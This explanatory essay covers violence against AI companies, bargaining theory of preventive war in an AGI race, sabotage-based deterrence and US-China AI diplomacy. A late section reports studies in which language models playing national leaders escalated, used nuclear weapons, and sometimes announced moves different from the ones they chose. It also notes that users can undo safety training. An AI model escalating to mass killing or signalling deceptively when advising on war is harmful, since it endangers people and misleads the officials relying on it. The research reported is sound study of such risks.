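At 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. About 80 minutes later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), identifies the man in both cases as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Police found him with kerosene, incendiary devices and a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. One part of the document was about "our impending extinction", and in another he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example.

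His earlier writing closely resembles what de Garis expected of Terrans. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he had published an essay that compared building AI to inviting a more advanced civilisation to conquer a weaker one. The essay also praised "The Warrior", who is willing to kill for his ideas.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that legally includes firebombs. San Francisco's district attorney also charged him with arson and the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. If convicted, he could be sentenced to 19 years to life, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*. He pleaded not guilty in May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads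 not guilty*. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his lawyer calling the case "a property crime at best". On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and the lawyer said his client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

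He may have had help. Leanne Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that detectives were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. Even if she was involved, two people are far too few to count as a Terran army.

Fear of extinction explains few of the other incidents. Two days after the firebombing, two people in their twenties allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car, but it is unclear whether they were targeting him. Earlier that month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes both shootings and the grievances behind the wider backlash. Writers and actors object that companies train AI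 on their work without paying them. People who live near data centres worry about electricity, water and often noise. Others fear that AI will escape human control.

The local grievances have produced much of the intimidation. A township treasurer in Michigan resigned in tears at a public meeting after receiving death threats over a planned data centre, according to Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes similar threats to officials elsewhere and arrests of residents at public meetings. In July, Extinction Rebellion climate activists threw balloons of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at the site of a future Microsoft data centre (Joe Wilkins, *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid*, 2026).

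Employees of AI companies have received threats too. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, report that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. One man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children over an alleged theft, not over any danger AI poses to humanity.

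The Montreal case is harder to classify. Late on 15 September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute, and police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby (The Canadian Press, *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested*, 2026). An AI summit was opening in the city (Global News, *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*, 2026). *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that vandals also hit the offices of a nearby AI company, that one slogan read "burn the data centers", and that the police later released the woman without conditions. Mila would be an odd target for Terrans, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction.

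None of these reports mentions a death. The only physical assault in the coverage was within the protest movement, where a founder of the group Stop AI allegedly attacked one of its leaders.

De Garis's forecast would require people who object to a local data centre and people who fear extinction to fight on the same side for the same goal, but their grievances differ. Building the data centre in another county would satisfy a family that objects to the noise, but not someone who expects the machines to kill everyone. The two groups can vote together, and each may make the other angrier, but most local opponents could settle for much less than the Terrans want.

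### The same quarrel in ordinary politics

The two organisations that come closest to Terran parties both reject violence. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. It condemned the attack on Altman's home and said the suspect's only involvement with the group was posting 34 messages on its public chat server. After he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

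Stop AI goes further in its tactics, though it too describes itself as nonviolent. Its founders were involved in PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, threw them out for wanting to break the law in protests. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the suspect joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting.

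Stop AI's history is less reassuring. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence during a dispute that led to an alleged assault, and then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed him that year. A violent faction might start in roughly this way, but so far the organisations have pushed such people out.

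Goldman also reports an argument about who is to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, thinks that constant talk of imminent extinction will drive some anxious young people to extremes even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing people who want a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks the Luddites, the 19th-century English textile workers who smashed machines, turned violent because nobody had listened to them. AI's promoters may share the blame. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Cody Combs (2026) cites experts who say that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

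Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano can both be right. A warning about extinction can be sincere, and even correct, and still push an unstable person towards violence. If Lubrano is right about the Luddites, the risk of violence also depends partly on whether opponents of AI can win anything by peaceful means.

Opponents of data centres can win at the local level. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states in the November 2026 elections, and sided with the opponents in nearly every one. In April, after the council of a town of 12,000 near St. Louis had approved a data centre, voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. Gizchina reports that more than 500 local governments have adopted restrictions on data centres.

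Indianapolis, where someone shot at the councilman's home, shows how much of the conflict takes place in ordinary institutions. Ryan Hedrick's *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (2026) reports that by July the city council was considering a pause on new data centres, although a city planning commission had just rejected the idea. By December opponents were campaigning to unseat councillors over the issue, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

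People who fear extinction have had less success. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI, but it has not become law. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. Such a ban is close to the central demand of de Garis's Terrans, and its supporters are pursuing it by introducing bills and seeking votes.

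### From scattered attacks to a war

De Garis deserves some credit for predicting attempts to kill AI executives and burn their buildings when few people took the subject seriously. One man is now accused of attempting both in a single night. More such attacks seem likely, and one may eventually kill someone.

But a few attacks on AI companies are weak evidence that a war is coming, because we would expect them even if it weren't. Bitter public quarrels often produce some violence. In the United States, people who sincerely regarded abortion as mass killing have bombed clinics and murdered doctors, and no civil war followed. It would be more worrying if a large organisation began to defend the attackers, or if soldiers or police began to take sides.

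Civil wars also need armed groups that can hold territory. In 1861 the American South had state governments, militias and a border. Supporters and opponents of AI live on the same streets, and some people have mixed views. They don't divide neatly by country either. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Stanford report in which 64% of Americans said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 52% of people worldwide, even though the US leads in building AI.

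De Garis addresses the lack of territory by having the Terrans take over a world government, but no such government exists. He also argues that the American and Chinese defence ministries would both be Cosmist, since neither could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. If so, his scenario is harder to defend, because the largest armies would be on one side before the war began, and the Terrans would have to win over or defeat their own countries' forces.

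It is also hard to see how a Terran attack could work. Killing an executive would not stop his company, let alone its rivals abroad. To prevent superhuman machines for long, the attackers would have to destroy chip factories and data centres in several countries and stop anyone from rebuilding them. Desperate people may attack without a workable plan, but a campaign of bombings and assassinations would be unlikely to kill billions. A small group could in principle kill on that scale with an engineered disease, but this would conflict with the Terrans' aim of saving the human species.

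That leaves states, and de Garis gives no reason why they would divide into Cosmists and Terrans. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the last technological change of this speed took about 50 years and two world wars to sort out, but neither war was between supporters and opponents of industrialization. The great powers on both sides built factories as fast as they could because factories made them strong, and governments have the same reason to want AI.

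The split could still happen if one great power banned superintelligence and another kept building it. The Terran side would then have an army, a territory and a reason to act before the other power succeeded. The United States would be in roughly that position if Congress passed a ban like Sanders and Casar's and China did not follow. It would probably try to negotiate a treaty first. If it did use force, perhaps by bombing Chinese data centres, it would be hard to tell how much of its motive was fear of extinction and how much was fear of falling behind.

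## Would states go to war over who gets it first?

An American president who cared nothing about human extinction might still bomb Chinese data centres, for fear of what China would do with a lead in AI. A Chinese leader could reason the same way about the United States. Either would be a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. The attacker may badly want superhuman machines itself and fear only that its rival will have them first.

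But both governments know that a war would consume lives and money. If they can roughly predict how it would end, they could agree on that result in advance and avoid those losses. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines what stops them, and his answer is the core of what political scientists call the bargaining model of war.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

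Suppose two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 100 to each of them. A has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, A gets 70 − 10 = 60 from war and B gets 30 − 10 = 20. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 leaves B with at least 20, so both would do better to accept it than to fight.

In symbols, let *V* be the value of the prize, *p* A's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* what the war would cost A and B. A split that gives A the amount *x* is at least as good as war for both sides if

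*pV* − *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *pV* + *b*

The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so as long as fighting costs something, there is a deal both sides prefer to war. Fearon found two main reasons they might not reach one.

One reason states may fail to agree on a split is private information. Suppose A's chance of winning is really 70%, but B doesn't know about some of A's weapons and thinks it is 40%. B then expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it will leave A no more than 50. A expects 70 − 10 = 60 and won't accept less, so no split satisfies both. A could tell B about the weapons, but B would expect A to claim to have them even if it didn't.

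The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose B is growing stronger, and tomorrow A's chance of winning will be only 20%. B could then get 80 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so A could get at most 30 of the territory. B can try to make up for this by giving A something today, but suppose the most it can give is 20. A attacks today because that gets it 60, while waiting gets it at most 20 + 30 = 50.

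Both would have preferred a deal in which B gave up 20 today and let A have 45 tomorrow. B would gladly promise this, but keeping the promise would leave it with 55 of the territory when it could get 70 by fighting, so A has no reason to believe B.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases. B can pay 20 today in all of them.

| | A's gain from war now | The most A can get by waiting | A's better choice |
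|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance falls from 70% to 20%, and war costs each side 10 | 60 | 50 | War |
| A's chance falls only to 40% | 60 | 70 | Waiting |
| A's chance falls to 20%, but war costs each side 40, as it might between nuclear powers | 30 | 80 | Waiting |
| War costs each side 40 today, but tomorrow B will be sure to win at no cost to itself | 30 | 20 | War |

In this model, nuclear weapons keep the peace by making war so destructive that even a large shift in power isn't worth fighting over. A decisive advantage for B could undo that, because B would no longer fear A's missiles and A could expect nothing from later bargaining. But A would still do better to wait and accept whatever B imposed if a war today would do it more than 50 in damage.

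Nobody can put numbers on these quantities for a war over AI. But in the model, the decision to attack depends on how big a shift in power leaders expect, how much harm they think a war would do them, and what the rising side could give up beforehand. The model also assumes that a war today settles the dispute. If bombing B's laboratories only delayed B by a year, A would suffer the harm of a war and then face the same problem again.

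### What a race for AGI does to the bargain

Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show which programs run there or how capable they are. Rendall and colleagues add that a state's leaders might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled their weapons. They think miscalculation would be especially likely in a crisis, when policymakers would have to decide quickly while coping with huge amounts of AI-generated data. Deception and propaganda, including by third parties, could make this worse.

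Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), she and her colleagues disagree about how to address it. Kreps fears a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, and she suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem, because companies and governments neglect safety and security when they hurry.

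The bargaining model suggests that Kreps is at most half right. Openness would reduce the problem of private information, but a faster race makes the commitment problem worse, because the same change in power happens in less time and the rising side has fewer chances to compensate its rival.

The commitment problem is unusually severe here. States often keep their promises because they would lose allies and trade by breaking them, but a state with a decisive advantage would not need to worry about those losses. Suppose the United States promised to respect China's borders and share the wealth from superintelligence. Even if the promise were sincere, the next president could break it, and China could rely only on the restraint of whoever was in office.

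Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might offer a way out by letting countries make binding commitments. For example, two rival governments could both inspect a system that refuses to help either conquer the other. Both sides would need to have such a system and trust it before the balance of power shifted. Nobody yet knows how to build one that would satisfy a suspicious rival.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses this problem to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The case for an American race usually assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds. If the advantage would not be decisive, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race.

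They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather that nobody raced, and races only because it fears that the other will. Reassurance can solve this problem, but it can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, spend part of it on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would let this happen without launching a preventive war. In the model's terms, his plan relies on the declining side not fighting during the only period when it still could. The plan also requires Washington to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules afterwards,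 or to overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses.

### Which side would attack?

The most systematic attempt to judge the danger comes from RAND, an American research organisation that works largely on defence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They found that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

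The leader may be more likely to attack than the laggard, though the usual story is the reverse. A state with a monopoly on AGI also faces decline if its rival is catching up. Its leaders have seen what AGI can do, so they don't have to rely on a forecast, and AGI may have given them weapons that make an attack easier. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act on a guess about the future, against an opponent that may already be stronger.

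The closest precedent is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it is reassuring. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, but their government didn't. It had few bombs at first, and an attack would have meant a huge war in Europe. A country with a monopoly on AGI might have quieter methods, such as disabling a rival's computers, which would make an attack more tempting.

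Beliefs probably matter more than anything else in such a calculation. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a version of the same research titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It sees an awkward choice for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may help them prepare but may also give them a reason to attack. Keeping quiet is hardly better. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it but more likely to ignore the risk of losing control of it.

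### Reasons to doubt that it would come to war

Fearon, who supplied the theory, doubts that it applies to AI in this way. In his chapter of the collection with Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear powers will still fear each other even with AGI. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at the first attempt, without ever having tested the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its missiles at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a state that AGI had made far richer and better armed could not safely invade a nuclear rival. Fearon worries more about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction than about war between great powers.

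If he is right, the situation in the last row of the table will never arise, and nuclear powers have little reason to fight over AGI. His argument is strong for machines somewhat better than today's, but weaker for superintelligence, because it requires us to predict the limits of something much cleverer than we are. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think an artificial superintelligence would have the sort of powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. That doesn't show it could find every submarine, but it does mean a government can't rule out the possibility.

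Even so, Brundage and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warn that unfounded fears could start a war. Fearon's argument would then prevent war only if leaders and their advisers found it convincing during a crisis.

Spying may keep leads short. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that China has advanced espionage and that American AI projects probably can't stop it from following their technical progress. Stolen software would reduce the shift in power, and better knowledge of American work would reduce the private information. But a good spy might report that an intelligence explosion had begun, and Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if there were clear evidence of one. Espionage therefore reduces the risk of war much more when it copies the technology than when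 it only observes it.

Leaders may also doubt that getting there first would bring a decisive advantage. IAPS notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appears to doubt that today's approach will lead to superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide AI work in China the way it does in Silicon Valley. It adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might not always work.

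Rendall and colleagues go further and doubt that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people linked to the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed the slogan.

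Disbelief is an unreliable basis for peace, however, because it could disappear quickly. If an American company announced that its machines were designing their own successors, and Chinese spies confirmed it, China's leaders might change their minds within weeks.

Practical obstacles would remain. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Bombing would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power to stop it from running computers, which Rendall and colleagues find hard to imagine. They still don't rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a shift in power that it feared. Some people may even regard defeat as worse than nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

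A war could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and that dispute could already lead to war. An AI race would make it more valuable to control the chip factories or deny them to the other side. A war over Taiwan seems more plausible than a sudden raid on a laboratory, because both governments have armed and planned for one for decades. If it happened, it might be hard to tell whether AI had caused it.

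Few of these wars would be apocalyptic in the sense of killing a tenth of humanity. Sabotage might kill nobody, and a conventional war over Taiwan would probably kill far fewer people than that. Killing a tenth of humanity would require a large nuclear exchange, most likely followed by famine. An apocalypse by this route is therefore less likely than a preventive attack, perhaps much less likely, though almost any fighting between these two countries could lead to nuclear war.

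### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (an AI executive) proposed in 2025 that states could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable its project. They might secretly sabotage its model's training or, if that failed, physically attack its data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The three call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

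They think the world is already close to this situation because AI projects are easy to disrupt, but it needs care to stay stable. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which summarises the proposal, recommends that states tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

In the bargaining model, sabotage is a less destructive substitute for war. A state that can hold its rival back through sabotage never has to choose between fighting now and surrendering later. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, offers some precedent. It destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the worm slowed its nuclear programme without ending it.

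*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, offers the most detailed criticism, arguing that the threat is not credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither would know when to strike, because no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and intelligence about the other side's models would be too unreliable to justify a war. Each might also hope to reach superintelligence before the other could react, in which case the threat would encourage haste.

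He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would still have enough missiles to retaliate. Under MAIM, striking first is the normal way to enforce the rules. Two nervous governments would watch each other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, and either might wrongly conclude that the other had made one.

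These objections are strong against bombing but weaker against covert sabotage. A saboteur who corrupts a training run doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets, and a delay of a few months might be enough to get a rival to resume negotiations. But secret sabotage is a weak deterrent. If the victim thinks a bug caused its model to fail, it won't be deterred, and if it guesses the truth, it may retaliate or move the work somewhere safer.

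### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) presents RAND's main alternative. In the Cold War, a nuclear force that could "ride out" a surprise attack and still retaliate gave its owner less reason to fire early. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to take a similar approach to AI by making its AI industry harder to knock out and developing defences against any weapons a rival's AI might produce. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

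Mazarr's own proposal is similar. He would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better American intelligence about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. He admits that the promises would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. His case assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, none of which gives either side a decisive advantage. That assumption would fail if AI research began to accelerate as sharply as some of the forecasts described earlier allow.

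Rideout conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which can keep the peace only if data centres remain vulnerable, because Rideout aims to make them resilient. A Chinese government that counted on being able to disable American projects might see hardening them as preparation for a bid for dominance, and feel it had to act before the work was finished. The plan's defences against a rival's new weapons are more promising. If each side could survive the other's AGI, it would lose less by coming second, and the shift in power that makes a preventive attack attractive would be smaller.

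Preparing to survive a rival getting AGI first is hard, since nobody knows what weapons AGI would make possible. But it has an advantage over sabotage. A government that expects to survive coming second can wait for better information, so a mistake about the other side's progress need not start a fight.

### What governments and players have done

Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The conflict was about other things, and Iran, which is not a contender in the race to AGI, was not trying to stop anyone from building it. Destroying these data centres would hardly have delayed AGI, because they mainly rent out computing to businesses and governments, and American companies train their leading models mostly in the United States.

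The strikes show that a state at war may treat an American company's computers as legitimate targets. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state at peace would start a war by bombing such computers, as a preventive attack on AI would involve.

Exercises give some idea of how officials might reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), published by RAND, reports the results of six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary American president. The participants first learned that China had decided to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

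Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those most worried about AI safety tended to favor an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantage. This fits the view that beliefs drive the danger, though a "more aggressive" response can mean speeding up American research as well as obstructing China's.

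Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which players act as technology companies and as governments, such as those of China and the United States. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The game probably exaggerates how often real governments would attack, because players risk nothing by attacking and may find it more interesting than negotiating. Still, players who think they are behind keep coming up with preventive attacks on their own.

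CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse deciding when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the report, includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to examine, but warns that they could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called such strikes the height of recklessness. Planning for an attack doesn't mean intending one, and an honest exercise might convince US officials that it wouldn't work, but Chinese officials can also read the report and may see it as a threat.

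The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

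The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

The incident channel could be more useful than the slogans. If a fire destroyed a Chinese data centre or a rogue American model broke into a Chinese network, officials could call each other before either government concluded that an attack had begun. That would help with the problem of private information. But nothing the two sides have announced would limit how fast either can advance or let either check what the other is building, so the commitment problem remains.

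Compliance with an agreement would be hard to verify even with goodwill. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, explain that inspectors could tell a nuclear weapons programme from most other industry, but that civilian and military AI are often the same software on the same chips. To verify a treaty on AI itself, each country would have to open its economic and military secrets to the other. They suggest a narrower arrangement in which leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military AI recognisable. China could then identify which American systems were weapons, but it still wouldn't know how soon a civilian laboratory might produce something more powerful than all of them.

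## People using advanced AI as a weapon

Even if the United States and China agreed on which machines count as weapons, people could still use them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote that AI is more likely to threaten humanity by letting a small group of people gain power over the rest than by fighting humanity itself, as it does in films. On this view, people will use the machines to kill.

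The argument assumes that advanced machines will mostly do what their owners want, that some owners will want to kill or to rule, and that the machines will make both much easier. It doesn't require misaligned AI, or even superintelligence. The last assumption is plausible mainly because mass killing has usually taken a lot of cooperation. A general needs soldiers who will fire, a terrorist needs people with rare skills, and a dictator needs officials who keep doing their jobs. Any of these people may refuse, reveal the plan or make mistakes, and AI could replace many of them.

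### Automated war

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe how an automated army could start a war by accident. Patrol systems on a tense border might begin firing at each other, or a system that predicts attacks might give a false warning. But Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons lead directly to a global catastrophe, because armed drones would take a very long time to kill a tenth of humanity.

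A lot depends on how far states let machines into decisions about using nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of these decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders, and a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar.

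Keeping a person in the decision has mattered before. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A machine might miss whatever made him doubtful, and an enemy might learn how to trick it. But machines don't panic, and they might sometimes decide more rationally than people, as Rendall and colleagues accept.

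A president may keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons but still rely on AI for everything that leads up to it. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and speed up escalation during a crisis.

### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models would act as national leaders. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree afterwards.

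GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike. About 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear strikes, or about one per game, since the eight nations took nearly 600 actions in each game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training averaged about 20 strikes per game. The reason it generated for one of them was "We have it! Let's use it." Companies don't normally release models in that state, but Rivera and colleagues point out that users can often undo safety training.

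Those models are long obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between the leaders of two fictional superpowers, loosely modelled on the early Cold War. On every turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each player also announced an intended action, which didn't have to match the one it chose.

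In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it faced itself.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
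|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it only because a game rule meant to imitate accidents sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. Opponents de-escalated only about a quarter of the time after nuclear threats or strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

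GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons as one of the six sides it played without a deadline and as all eight it played with one. The rules probably explain part of the difference, because the player who escalated further gained territory and a player who was behind when time ran out lost for good. A real leader who loses a province still has the rest of the country, and so has a reason not to risk it by escalating.

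*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. In its game, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the AI players could make any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons, but they began using nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

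In a much larger test, Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. When a model had to choose how far to escalate, it chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. It chose to threaten or use them between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model.

This looks far calmer than Payne's result partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. A small risk on each decision grows quickly in a long crisis. If players fired 1.9% of the time, the highest rate in the larger study, and each decision were independent, somebody would still fire in almost half of such games. Payne's models fired more often than that.

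The answers were also unstable. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it recommended a nuclear option sometimes but not always. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the two countries' real policies. Language seems to matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

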